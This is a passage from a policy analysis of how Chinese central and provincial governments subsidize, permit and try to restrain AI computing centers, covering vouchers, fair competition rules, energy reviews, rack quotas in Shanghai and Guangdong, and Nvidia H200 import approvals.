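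Other places have less precise conditions. Zhuhai's draft offers vouchers only for computing that a company buys through the city's own platform, so whoever admits suppliers to the platform also controls the subsidized market. Jiangxi asks suppliers for "localized" service capacity but doesn't define the word, which could mean a support team or a data center in the province. Neither Jiangxi's rules nor Shenzhen's guides reserve any machines for small local firms, though Jiangxi's low minimum payment helps such firms in practice.

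Several governments also favor Chinese chips. Under Wenzhou's subsidy rates, a customer pays 70 yuan for home-grown computing priced at 100 yuan. Other computing would have to be priced below about 78 yuan before the subsidy to be cheaper for the customer. This advantage disappears for large users because everyone's subsidy is capped at 500,000 yuan. Shanghai offers up to 10 percent of the cost of building home-grown computing facilities. The Yizhuang zone's 2025 guide offers cloud companies up to 10 percent of what they spend on servers with Chinese AI chips, capped at 10 million yuan.

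The preference for Chinese chips is mainly a national policy, and it favors a chipmaker in Shanghai as much as a local one. The Yizhuang award also sets local conditions, requiring the cloud company to install its servers in the zone and offer them on the zone's computing platform.

### Fair competition rules

China has rules against much of this. The Fair Competition Review Regulations (2024), in force since August of that year, require officials to check draft policies for harm to competition before adopting them. Article 8 bans policies that limit customers to particular suppliers. The market regulator's implementing measures (2025) add more specific bans. Governments may not use rewards or unreasonable supplier lists to steer customers toward particular companies. They may not discriminate against goods from elsewhere when giving subsidies, or require an outside company to move its registration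 to their area to receive one. They also may not require outside companies to open a branch before doing business or bidding for public contracts.

Shenzhen's supplier list comes close to some of these limits. The city could argue that any supplier that meets the conditions can join the list, and that others can still sell without vouchers. But the branch requirement looks hard to justify if a supplier could serve Shenzhen customers equally well from another province.

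The measures do let a government restrict competition to protect national security or to promote technology and independent innovation, but only if no less harmful policy would work and the government sets a time limit or a condition for ending the restriction. This exception could fairly easily cover a preference for Chinese chips, but requiring a supplier to have an office in Shenzhen would be much harder to justify on national security grounds.

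Enforcement depends heavily on local officials. The department that drafts a policy reviews it first. If the city government will issue the policy, the city's market regulator, which is part of the same government, also reviews it. But anyone can report a suspected violation, and higher-level regulators can carry out spot checks, summon officials and recommend disciplinary action in serious cases.

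The reviews do change some policies. Xin (2026), in the newspaper Legal Daily, reports that regulators at all levels had reviewed 90,600 draft policies since August 2024 and asked for changes to more than 15,000, about one in six. Yan and Li (2023) studied an earlier stage of the review system and found that the gap in subsidies between state-owned and private companies narrowed after it began. This is encouraging, but the finding is about companies' ownership, not their location.

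The national regulator published ten corrected cases in August 2026, none of which involved computing subsidies. One city environment bureau had required outside agencies to have a registered branch and an office in the city before they could take part in a selection, a condition much like Shenzhen's. A province had offered shipowners up to 3 million yuan per vessel for buying green ships made in the province. A district data bureau had given 200,000 yuan to each company that joined the district's register of larger software firms. The governments, which the regulator didn't name, have revised all ten policies.

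The regulator may still object to the vouchers, even though none of its ten cases involved computing. Those cases came from spot checks in 2024 and 2025, when many of the schemes were new, and the regulator called the cases a first batch. It has since been getting stricter. In spring 2026 it asked for comments on draft amendments meant to strengthen the reviews against local protection. In July it announced another round of spot checks and said it would publicly name governments that fail to correct problems (Qianlong, a Beijing news site, 2026).

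### Wasted money and cheaper start-ups

The failures described earlier, such as unclaimed vouchers and branches that companies open only to collect subsidies, are not equally expensive. A local government that misjudges demand is much better off if it offered vouchers than if it built a computing center, because the money for unclaimed vouchers stays in its budget, while the money for an empty center has already been spent.

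Paying after delivery also limits the damage from bad applicants. A planning official in an eastern city told Wang and colleagues that some AI companies take government money and then fail or disappear, leaving few assets to recover. Shenzhen's rules prevent such a company from disappearing with a cash grant, because the bureau pays the supplier for computing that the customer has already used. But the bureau can't easily tell whether a company would have bought the same computing without the voucher, in which case the subsidy only raised the company's profits.

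The best argument for vouchers is that they make it cheaper to start a company. Young firms may not have collateral for a loan, and some need an expensive training run to find out whether their idea works. With a voucher in Shenzhen, a new company would pay 400,000 yuan of a 1 million yuan computing bill.

This argument is stronger for small vouchers for many users than for the largest schemes. A company that can sign an 80 million yuan computing contract has usually found investors already, while a start-up with a 300,000 yuan bill is too small to qualify for Shenzhen's scheme. Local officials may still prefer the bigger company because it looks better in an investment report and might bring its suppliers to the area.

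### How a province might hand out a compute quota

No province has a compute quota to distribute today. But if an international agreement capped China's computing power and Beijing chose to allocate it through the provinces, some of the administrative system would already exist. In Jiangxi, the provincial planning and industry departments approve voucher claims, the finance department manages the budget, and cities organize the applications in their areas. Users and suppliers register on a provincial computing platform. Officials could use much the same procedure to distribute computing power instead of yuan, though they would need far better checks on how many chips each user had.

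Provinces would probably give quota to local companies first. Voucher schemes usually require a local address, and some also require local staff or premises. Similar conditions on quotas would put a developer from Hangzhou at a disadvantage in Inner Mongolia. Provinces would also have to choose between supporting a few large users, as Beijing did with its 80 million yuan minimum, and many small ones, as in Jiangxi.

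Cutting everyone's share when applications exceeded the quota would be simple, but this works better for subsidies than for computing power. A company whose subsidy falls from 20 percent to 10 can still finish its training run. If it received half the chips it expected, the run would take about twice as long and might not fit on those chips at all.

Quotas would probably also tempt officials more than vouchers do. Each voucher costs the local government money, which limits how many it can issue. Giving a company a larger compute quota would cost the government nothing, although other users would get less. A province could offer quotas to attract companies, or give them only to companies that rented from its state-owned firm's computing center, to keep that center busy.

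The fair competition rules might limit how far a province could favor local firms when dividing its quota, but the province could invoke the national security exception, which would be more convincing under an international AI agreement than it is for vouchers. Discrimination would also do more harm with quotas than with vouchers, because a company without a voucher can still rent computing at full price from any provider, while a company without a quota could not legally use the computing at all. Its best option might be to move to a province more willing to give it a quota.

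## How has Beijing tried to stop duplicate construction, and has it worked?

Beijing has tried to control where local governments build data centers since 2021, and which projects they may join since 2025. Its published measures set conditions for projects but don't limit the total computing power a province or the country may have.

### Steering data centers to the hubs

The NDRC, MIIT and the national internet and energy regulators published the plan for hub nodes in May 2021, and by February 2022 they had approved all eight. Within the hubs they set aside ten smaller areas, called clusters, for large new data centers. The approvals required the first part of each cluster to fill at least 65 percent of its racks, the cabinets that hold servers. In late 2021 the regulators also told local governments to stop offering land and tax concessions to new data centers outside the hubs.

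Much of the enforcement fell to the same regions that wanted the data centers. Yang and He (2022) reported in *“东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* that the western hubs were writing their own entry standards for the clusters and prioritizing upgrades to existing data centers. Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Center, told them that filling empty racks in central and western China was one of the program's original purposes. Yet Qingyang's plan, published a month after the program's launch, called for 150,000 new racks by the end of 2023. The city started seven projects worth nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2022.

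Wang also suggested that eastern and western cities share the GDP and tax revenue from computing. Without such a deal, an eastern city that sends its computing to Gansu gives up the investment and the tax, so it has good reason to build its own center too.

In December 2023 the NDRC, the NDA and three other agencies set a target for the hub regions to account for at least 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. The target doesn't stop construction elsewhere, because if the hubs added 600 EFLOPS, the other provinces could add 400 and the country would still meet it. Cities also use the document that set the target for purposes that have little to do with limiting construction. Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration (2026) cited it when they invited suppliers to connect their machines to the city's dispatching platform.

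Reports of empty centers were common by then or soon after. Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) summarized Chinese media investigations that found operators had overestimated demand and lacked the skills for complex AI work. China planned to set up 50 intelligent computing centers by 2025, but by one estimate 70 were already under construction.

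### The 2025 review

The NDRC began a nationwide review of data centers in early 2025. Reuters reported on it that July, in an article carried by Malay Mail, citing a document and two people familiar with the matter. The NDRC was looking more closely at projects planned after March 20 and had banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted to screen out projects without a contract to sell their computing power and those below a minimum utilization rate. Reuters' source didn't give the thresholds, and the NDRC didn't comment.

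Requiring a purchase contract makes sense because a customer has to commit money and the project no longer depends on an official's forecast. But that customer can be a local state firm. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments often built without considering demand because they expected government bodies and state firms to buy the computing. A local government might also get around the ban on small projects by planning a bigger center.

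In July 2025, at a meeting in Beijing on urban development, Xi Jinping complained that officials always proposed the same few things, namely AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes him as then asking, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, put the remarks on its front page, so local officials would have seen them. But in them Xi didn't tell any particular province to stop, so each governor could assume he meant somebody else.

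The NDRC followed in August, when one of its officials, Zhang Kailin, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" and said that provinces should develop AI according to their own strengths. Fortune (2025) points out that the NDRC didn't specify which part of the AI industry needed restraint. Zhang was speaking at a briefing on a national plan to speed up AI development, so local officials received the warning while also being strongly encouraged to expand.

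### Rumors and published plans in 2026

In January 2026, Xi again called for faster progress on Chinese technology while telling officials not to "blindly or recklessly rush in all at once", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). By the spring, according to Wang and colleagues, the central government had set thresholds for computing centers built by local governments and state firms. It applied them through project approvals and technical standards, and used them to push construction toward the hubs.

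On July 8, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) reported a rumor that regulators including the NDRC and MIIT had circulated new guidance on the types of data center that local governments may build. The rumor remains unconfirmed but is plausible, because the NDRC had already restricted small projects a year earlier and Chinese regulators often give such instructions without publishing them. If the guidance exists, its early effect was hard to see. Dongguan announced its 100 billion yuan park the same month, and Chen found that towns and counties were winning new investments from some major cities.

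The documents Beijing did publish that summer mostly encourage building. On July 20 the cabinet heard the results of an inspection of six national infrastructure networks, including one for computing. The cabinet called for faster construction with secure funding, partly to support investment, and for more attention to how the networks are used (新华社, 2026). Three days later the NDRC and the energy regulator issued a renewable energy plan under which regions should plan new data centers together with wind and solar power (National Business Daily, 2026). This repeats the aim of a May plan to gather computing facilities "in an orderly way" near new energy sources (GMT8 Press, *Four departments*, 2026).

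The central guidelines of October 2026 on "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth through advanced technology, take a similar approach. People's Daily Online's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) lists a national computing network among the guidelines' tasks, mentions no limit on local construction, and praises regions for finding different niches.

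The most practical change of 2026 may be in how officials approve projects. The Securities Times reports in *智算中心“满载”与“闲置”并存* (2026) that under the new approach, a project needs orders before it is approved, and a specialist company then runs the center. This resembles the NDRC's contract test of 2025. If officials check who placed the orders, the requirement could prevent many of the worst projects. The newspaper's account is favorable, but there is little evidence yet on whether the new centers stay full.

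### Getting round the restrictions

The central limits apply to local governments and state firms that build computing centers. Wang and colleagues describe two of the ways some localities have obtained a center without having the government or a state firm build it outright.

In the first, a private company builds the center, leases out the computing power, and takes over part of the local government's work of attracting other firms. The project then counts as private investment, so restrictions on state builders don't apply.

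In the second, a local state firm buys servers and other equipment but doesn't build a center. It can install the machines in an existing data center and offer the computing to small local companies. The manager of one such firm in eastern China said openly that this gets round "window guidance", the Chinese term for informal instructions from regulators. He added that it puts less strain on the firm's cash flow, leaves it with AI chips as assets and helps the government attract investment.

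His point about cash flow is only partly reassuring. If a center costs 1 billion yuan, including 600 million for servers, a state firm that buys only the servers spends 400 million yuan less, but all of its money goes into the part of the center that loses value fastest.

The private arrangement is less clearly a failure of policy. If the company uses its own money and finds its own customers, Beijing has got what it wanted, because a business now bears the risk. If the local government has promised to rent whatever the company can't sell, public money is still at risk, and that risk is harder for central officials to see. Wang and colleagues don't say how often localities use either method or how many of the private builders have such promises.

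### Cancelled projects

Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The increase may be a strong reaction to pressure from the central government, though there are two reasons to doubt this.

Almost 14 of those 18 months came before the NDRC's cutoff of March 20, and Reuters links the cancellations to local governments' own worries about returns, though the review may have caused some of the later ones. Construction was also growing faster than cancellations. By Reuters' count of procurement documents, state investment in these centers rose roughly tenfold, from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, while cancellations per year rose about sixfold. Spending and numbers of projects aren't directly comparable, but the share of projects that failed may not have risen.

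The state invested another 12.4 billion yuan by late July 2025, close to the previous year's pace, so the surge may have leveled off, at least in public procurement. But Reuters' figures don't include centers that private firms build for local governments, so a shift to that workaround would look like a slowdown.

The national totals show no slowdown. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, put intelligent computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 (*人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, 2025). A year later, after Xi's question and the NDRC's warnings, the total was 2,185 EFLOPS.

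### Concentration in the hubs

The restrictions may have changed where construction took place, even if they didn't reduce it. CGTN reported that the eight hubs had more than 80 percent of AI capacity by March 2026. That would suggest the policy was very successful, since the 2023 target was only 60 percent of new capacity.

The 80 percent figure is hard to reconcile with earlier ones. CAICT reports, from NDA data, that the hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS of total computing capacity in early 2025, of which 80.8 percent, or about 174 EFLOPS, was for AI. National AI capacity was then roughly 750 EFLOPS, so the hubs held less than a quarter of it. To reach 80 percent a year later, they would have had to add more than 1,300 EFLOPS, but the whole country added only about 1,130. The two counts must use different definitions. Perhaps the earlier one covers only the clusters and the later one covers each entire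 hub region.

If so, 80 percent is less impressive than it seems. The hubs extend into 14 provincial-level units that together produce more than half of China's GDP, including Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. These places would hold a large share of the country's chips even without any policy. Reuters also found that most of the state investment in the first half of 2025 went to Xinjiang, which is outside the hubs.

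Regions cooperate on some of that building. Chongqing's city government (2026) wants access to 100,000 P of AI computing by 2027, and it encourages companies to help build a shared base in Xinjiang, where power is cheap. This is probably better than putting all the machines in Chongqing, even though it moves them out of a hub.

### Expansion within the rules

A region inside a hub can follow Beijing's location policy and still build an enormous amount of computing capacity. Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). Projects already in operation account for 7.46 percent of that, or about 55 billion yuan. The region had 277 EFLOPS in May 2026. If capacity grew in proportion to investment, the full plan would bring the region to about 3,700 EFLOPS, far more than the whole country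 had in June. The actual figure could differ, because chip prices change and regions don't always carry out their plans.

Trivium China asks whether expansion on this scale conflicts with orders not to overbuild. The central government did not seem to think so. Details of the expansion came out while Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang was touring data centers in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia to promote the national network.

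Guangdong's five-year computing plan (2026), issued in late November, sets a target of more than 1,000 EFLOPS by 2028 and more than 2,500 by 2030, and the province hopes to reach 4,000. The plan calls for building "moderately" ahead of demand but not excessively. It encourages large data centers to gather in Shaoguan, the province's national cluster, but also gives a computing role to the areas around Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shantou, Yangjiang and Zhanjiang, so most of the province is included.

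Districts have targets too. State investors in Futian, a district of Shenzhen, aim for 80,000 P by 2030, according to 中金在线's *国资下场，“十五五”剑指80000P，深圳福田算力跑出“加速度”* (2026). That is more than the roughly 62,000 P that the whole of Shenzhen had built or under construction in March 2025. A ban on small projects doesn't keep state money out of projects this large.

### What utilization figures measure

Officials and journalists usually judge waste by utilization, but they mean several different things by it. The table shows four common measures, with made-up values for one center.

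| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | Share of racks that hold servers | 90% |
| Rental rate | Share of installed computing power under contract | 80% |
| Active time | Share of rented hours in which the chips are working | 50% |
| Model FLOPS utilization | Speed achieved in training, as a share of the chips' theoretical maximum | 40% |

The manager of this center could correctly say that customers had taken 80 percent of its computing power, even though the chips did only 16 percent of the work they could do in theory (the product of the last three figures). CAICT says that model FLOPS utilization of 40 to 50 percent is fairly good, because chips in a large cluster lose time waiting for data and for one another.

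Reuters got its estimate of 20 to 30 percent utilization from four sources but didn't say which measure they used. The China Securities Journal (2026) quotes Xia Lixue, chief executive of the computing company Infinigence AI, who put average utilization at intelligent computing centers below 60 percent. The two figures may describe different things, so they don't show that utilization doubled in a year. Fang Lei, chairman of the cloud company DataCanvas, told the same newspaper that most customers other than developers of large models struggle to use their chips more than 20 percent of the time in a single application. He compared them to someone who rents a car for a month and drives it for two or three days.

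These executives also have something to sell. Xia's company makes different chips work together, and Fang's charges customers only for the computing they use. A manager at the computer maker Sugon made a remarkable claim about his own firm's service, telling Guiyang Daily (2026) that shared scheduling had raised utilization across a network from under 50 percent to full load.

Utilization also varies widely around the averages. CAICT says that centers led by local governments and state firms in particular still need to become more useful. But it reports that a center in Ningbo has kept its utilization above 80 percent, and that one in Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei, passed 80 percent three months after launching a new set of AI models. Lichuan has cheap hydropower and some local customers, including a satellite station next to the center, but it is outside the hubs and has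 few universities, so an official applying the central rules strictly might well have rejected the center.

### Idle machines during a shortage

Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, cannot get enough AI chips. Tang Daosheng, who runs its cloud business, told the China Securities Journal that computing power had always been in rather short supply and that no chipmaker had enough capacity to meet demand. Tencent's capital spending grew by only 3 percent in 2025, less than planned, mainly because it couldn't buy the chips it wanted. In September 2025, soon after the reports of a glut, CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025) said that the gap between supply and demand was still widening.

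Shortages can exist alongside idle centers because computing power isn't a uniform product. The Securities Times found that high-end centers couldn't meet demand while a lot of low-end capacity stood idle. Wang Yaran (2026), in *算力供给：短缺与闲置并存*, likewise blames a mismatch between existing computing power and what users need.

Size is a large part of the mismatch. According to CAICT, training a large general-purpose model takes a cluster of around ten thousand advanced chips with a combined speed of at least 1 EFLOPS. A typical local center has a few hundred P. Ten such centers have enough combined speed, but the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and ordinary connections between cities are too slow for that. In one test, China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometers apart with more than 95 percent of the efficiency of a single cluster, but such tests need very fast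 dedicated lines, which most local centers don't have.

Small centers can still adapt existing models to a particular industry or run them for users. For this work, the chips are more often the problem. Xia says that Chinese centers use more than ten kinds of chips, with different programming tools and different ways of communicating. A company that wrote its software for Nvidia chips may need weeks to move it to Huawei's, and may decide that a cheap idle center isn't worth the work. United States export controls make this worse by limiting the supply of the chips that most developers know best.

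Distance matters less than it used to. Reuters reported in 2025 that many western centers had missed the program's target of a maximum delay of 20 milliseconds. By March 2026, according to the China Securities Journal, all connections between the hubs, and from every province to the hubs, were within that limit. The delay between Hami and Chongqing is 50 milliseconds, so this can't be true of every route, but it may be true of the route from each province to its nearest hub. CAICT gives typical limits of about 50 milliseconds for a text chat service and 200 for generating images. A center in Hami could therefore generate images for users in Chongqing but would be poorly suited to running a chatbot for them.

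Moving the data remains a cost. Tang points out that a customer's data may be in the south while the spare chips are in the north, and that sending large amounts of data over long distances wastes resources. But transmission prices are falling quickly. Fang says the price of a fast line between Jinan and Beijing fell from more than 1 million yuan a year in about 2024 to between 200,000 and 300,000 yuan two years later.

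Rental contracts also create idle time that a center's own figures may not show. Fang says some of his smaller customers needed chips only now and then, but would have had to sign traditional contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. Paying by use, they spent about 2 million yuan in a year. Under a traditional contract, the center would have reported those machines as fully rented, and other customers could not have used them even when they were idle.

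Better scheduling and pricing could therefore bring some idle machines into use, but they can't upgrade old chips, so many of the low-end centers will probably never find enough customers.

### Does Beijing want less construction?

One reading is that Beijing can't control the provinces. The central government has warned about waste for years, and Xi has done so personally, yet provinces still plan to multiply their capacity. Wang and colleagues show that local officials have also found ways around the rules. If regulators did circulate new guidance in July 2026, they presumably thought the earlier rules hadn't done enough.

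The other reading is that Beijing wants the volume of construction and objects only to the waste. Fortune took this view in 2025, when it described the government as looking for a more calibrated approach that wouldn't slow overall progress. Much more evidence now supports it. The NDRC has cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030, twice the five-year figure officials gave in early 2025, though the two may not cover the same things. The state-owned Bank of China and its partners have promised at least 300 billion yuan in financing for computing, with support for 100 major centers. Power planning also suggests that the government isn't trying to hold down construction. Tan Hongjiang of the National Energy Administration (2026) expects the electricity used for computing to grow by more than 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year,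 reaching 800 billion in 2030, or about 6 percent of national consumption.

The second reading also fits the design of the rules better. Beijing has set conditions on location, ownership, size and customers, but it hasn't given any province a maximum. Inner Mongolia isn't defying a central order by planning a thirteenfold expansion inside a hub, so its plan is little evidence of whether Beijing could stop it.

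Beijing has had less success with the problems it did try to prevent. It wanted local governments out of small projects, but some returned through private partners or by buying servers. It also wanted fewer idle machines, but the Securities Times still found many in September 2026. Beijing's mixed signals are part of the problem. A mayor who builds too little may look bad when the cabinet's inspectors arrive, but neither Reuters nor Wang and colleagues mention any official whom Beijing punished for an empty data center.

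A national compute cap would require Beijing to limit total computing power, which it hasn't yet tried. Waste would then matter more, because idle chips in a county data center would use up part of an allowance that Tencent could have used. The existing restrictions would be a poor model for enforcing the cap, since they depend on who builds a center. A quota that counted every chip, whoever owned it, would cover both the private firm's leased machines and the servers that the state firm put in someone else's building.

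## Which decisions about computing power are made in Beijing, and which in the provinces?

Provincial and local officials mostly decide whether a large computing center gets built, while central officials decide which foreign chips may go into it. Suppose the AI developer from Hangzhou wants to build a 100-megawatt center in Inner Mongolia, enough to power about 70,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling. The developer is invented, but the permissions it would need already exist, independent of any international cap.

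### From filing to the first customer

The developer would start at the local planning office. A private company usually only has to file a data center project there, and officials don't judge whether it is a good investment. A government-funded center needs to have its feasibility study approved, and Shanghai's draft energy review rules generally require it to pass the energy review first.

The local office also has to apply central rules on location, including the preference for hub clusters. Under the central government's July 2024 plan for greener data centers, a city whose data centers fill less than half their racks shouldn't normally plan another large one.

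The city or county then provides the land. This is the step where local governments have the most freedom.

The energy review is harder to pass. Since September 2025, NDRC measures have banned companies from starting construction before a project passes, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). Inner Mongolia's version of the rules also bans anyone from operating a center that skipped the review. The national measures add carbon emissions to the review and give the central government more authority over it, according to China Policy's *carbon emissions to be included in energy conservation review system* (2025).

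Authorities below the central government still conduct most reviews. Under Zhejiang's draft rules, a project's size would determine who reviews it. The draft measures energy in tons of coal equivalent, which the last two columns of the table convert into average power and number of H100s.

| Yearly energy use (tons of coal equivalent) | Reviewer | Average power | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
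| 500,000 or more, in key sectors | NDRC | 190 MW or more | 136,000 or more |
| 50,000 up to the NDRC's threshold | Province | 46 to 190 MW | 33,000 to 136,000 |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | City, on the province's behalf | 9 to 46 MW | 6,600 to 33,000 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | City | 5 to 9 MW | 3,300 to 6,600 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | County | 1 to 5 MW | 700 to 3,300 |

The conversion counts a kilowatt-hour as 0.123 kilograms of coal, the amount with the same energy as the electricity. The top row uses about 0.3 kilograms, roughly what a power station burns to produce a kilowatt-hour, because officials use whichever of two conversions gives the higher result for the NDRC's threshold.

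Inner Mongolia's regional government would therefore review the energy use of the 100-megawatt center. The NDRC would review even a 190-megawatt center only if data centers count as a key sector, and Zhejiang's draft leaves the list of key sectors to the central government. A province can apparently approve the energy use of a center with more than 100,000 H100s, about 5 percent of China's AI computing capacity in June 2026, without consulting Beijing.

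The review doesn't seem to have slowed the growth of computing in Inner Mongolia. Electricity use for computing in its hub grew by an average of 66.5 percent a year over the three years to 2025, according to People's Daily. The average for all eight hubs was 39.5 percent.

A state firm that buys enough servers and installs them in somebody else's building may also need a review, because Shaanxi's rules treat a project that consists only of purchases as started when the equipment arrives and installation begins. But a university with 100 H100s would fall far below the lowest threshold in Zhejiang's draft, although the MIRI treaty draft would require it to keep those chips in a monitored facility.

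Local planning commissions also check compliance. In late 2025 Beijing's municipal planning commission inspected several data centers at random and found no violations at those it named.

The developer next needs a grid connection. In most of China it would deal with State Grid or China Southern Power Grid, which the central government controls. For the Shaoguan cluster in Guangdong, China Southern Power Grid planned five 220-kilovolt substations, along with two 500-kilovolt stations to collect wind and solar power. Western Inner Mongolia is an exception. The regional government owns the grid company there, so regional officials also have influence over this step. Reuters journalists Pan and Baptista report that the central energy plan for 2026 to 2030 also encourages direct connections between data centers and green power plants, which could make a developer less dependent on the grid.

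The developer wouldn't need a telecom license to train its own models. It would need one to rent out server space, as Zhong Lun's *A Legal Guide to the Internet Data Center Industry* (2023) explains. MIIT licenses companies that operate in several provinces, and its provincial branches license those that operate in one. The branches answer to MIIT, not the provincial government, so a governor can't decide who may sell computing power.

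### Shanghai's competition for energy

Shanghai has far less energy to spare than Inner Mongolia, and for several years companies had to compete for the right to use the city's energy in a data center. The city chose six projects in November 2019 and twelve in June 2020. By the end of 2020 it had made room for about 60,000 new racks through these competitions. Winners still had to pass the energy review, and the city's economy and informatization commission warned in January 2021 that slow construction would count against both the company and its district in later rounds.

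In April 2021 the commission and the city's planners issued *关于做好2021年本市数据中心统筹建设有关事项的通知* (2021), which set the terms for about 30,000 more racks. They counted a standard rack as 6 kilowatts, so the round came to about 180 megawatts before cooling. The call for applications, *关于征集本市2021年拟新建数据中心项目的通知* (2021), limited each project to between 18 and 30 megawatts, so the round had room for ten projects at most.

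Each applicant needed written support from its district government. Experts then assessed the project's purpose, location and technology. The city preferred centers that would serve finance, AI or advanced manufacturing. A new building could use at most 0.3 kilowatt-hours on cooling and other overheads for every kilowatt-hour its computers used.

To qualify, a project had to generate annual tax of at least 1 million yuan per mu of land (about 667 square meters) and at least 10,000 yuan per kilowatt. For an 18-megawatt center, the per-kilowatt minimum was 180 million yuan a year. Revenue had to reach 200,000 yuan per kilowatt, or 3.6 billion yuan for the same center. Under the April notice, projects earn no points for exceeding these minimums, though officials are supposed to favor projects with high economic output.

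Few data centers could earn that much from rent, but an applicant could count its customers' sales as well as its own. The city didn't let two projects in the same round rely on the same contracts or economic promises, presumably to avoid counting the same revenue twice. Data centers themselves pay little tax, so Shanghai gave energy to those whose customers would pay more.

The officials clearly expected companies to see energy-use quotas as worth trading. They banned speculation in quotas and the splitting of projects into smaller ones. A district couldn't transfer a closed factory's energy allowance to a data center. A company that won a quota could lose it if it wasn't ready to build within four months, and it couldn't change the project's owner, shareholders or address until five years after the data center opened.

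The final decision still named individual companies. The 2021 list of winners gives priority to Lingang, a coastal development zone, and shows the racks and megawatts for each project. Baosight, a software company in the state-owned Baowu steel group, received 3,000 racks and 18 megawatts in Baoshan district.

Shanghai then moved some of the responsibility to its districts. Under the commission's late 2022 call for projects, districts did the first screening, ranked their candidates and had to fit the projects' energy use within their own targets. The minimum tax per kilowatt stayed the same, but projects now had to get at least 10 percent of their electricity from green sources. The 2023 list named projects that met the city's building guidelines, whereas the 2021 list had explicitly granted energy.

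In January 2025 the commission issued separate guidelines for intelligent computing centers, covering location, size, AI equipment, energy efficiency and monitoring. The notice that introduced them requires applicants to follow the city's controls throughout a center's life, but it doesn't offer a fixed number of racks or announce a competition. It isn't clear whether Shanghai has held another round since 2023. The city still checks the centers' energy use, and its 2026 inspections cover computing facilities with 800 or more standard racks.

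### Guangdong's rack numbers

Guangdong went further and set a number for each city where it wanted large data centers. In 2019, all 21 of its cities had data centers, but only about 62 percent of the racks were in use. The province's plan for 2021 to 2025, *广东省5G基站和数据中心总体布局规划（2021—2025年）* (2020), chose nine cities for the larger centers. Guangzhou and Shenzhen could add only centers with up to 3,000 racks, and the other ten could generally add only centers with up to 1,000.

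| Cluster city | Other cities it would serve | Racks in 2020 | Racks planned for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaoguan | Guangzhou | 11,539 | 126,325 |
| Huizhou | Dongguan | 24,065 | 95,658 |
| Qingyuan | Foshan | 45,284 | 77,214 |
| Shanwei | Shenzhen | 12,603 | 72,035 |
| Zhanjiang | Maoming, Yangjiang | 17,306 | 50,409 |
| Shantou | Chaozhou, Jieyang | 14,995 | 49,506 |
| Yunfu | Jiangmen | 4,721 | 25,970 |
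| Zhaoqing | Zhongshan, Zhuhai | 2,757 | 20,433 |
| Meizhou | Heyuan | 1,724 | 17,358 |

The planners started from each cluster's existing racks and the share in use. They assumed that data would grow by 35 percent a year at first and 25 percent later, and aimed to have 75 percent of racks in use by 2025. Shaoguan, which would take over work from Guangzhou, was to grow elevenfold, while Qingyuan, where two-thirds of the racks were empty, was to grow less than twofold. A company had to fill 60 percent of a center's racks before it could apply to expand.

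The province's control over energy helped enforce the numbers. The province promised to find the energy for new projects in the nine clusters. Any other city that wanted a large center for a company's own use had to offset the center's energy use and find the quota itself. The center would also lose the province's discount on electricity.

Even so, the province didn't fully control where the racks went. The nine targets add up to about 535,000 racks, while the plan expected around 1 million across the province. Almost half would have to go to cities where only small or medium-sized centers were supposed to be built. Limiting the size of each center therefore didn't cap a city's total number of racks.

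In 2022 the central government made Shaoguan the national cluster for the Greater Bay Area and raised the target there to 500,000 racks by 2025, about four times Guangdong's figure. The province's original plan has now expired, and the computing plan that replaced it in November 2026 sets its targets in EFLOPS.

The change of unit makes sense because racks are a poor measure of computing power. Guangdong's standard rack was 2.5 kilowatts, less than half of Shanghai's. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as four standard racks in Guangdong. These two schemes show that Chinese officials can ration space and electricity among cities and companies, but neither rationed computing power itself.

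### Permission to buy Nvidia chips

The central government deals with companies directly when they want to import Nvidia chips. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips, but these were in short supply.

By July 2026 Beijing was ready to make exceptions for the more powerful H200. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many chips it wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, which *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) puts at less than half of what companies had requested. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?*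 (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still pursuing self-sufficiency.

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 of the first H200s in August (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Other companies could follow, according to Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026). An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so the 20,000 chips added roughly 20 EFLOPS, or 1 percent of the national total. The full 200,000 would add about 9 percent.

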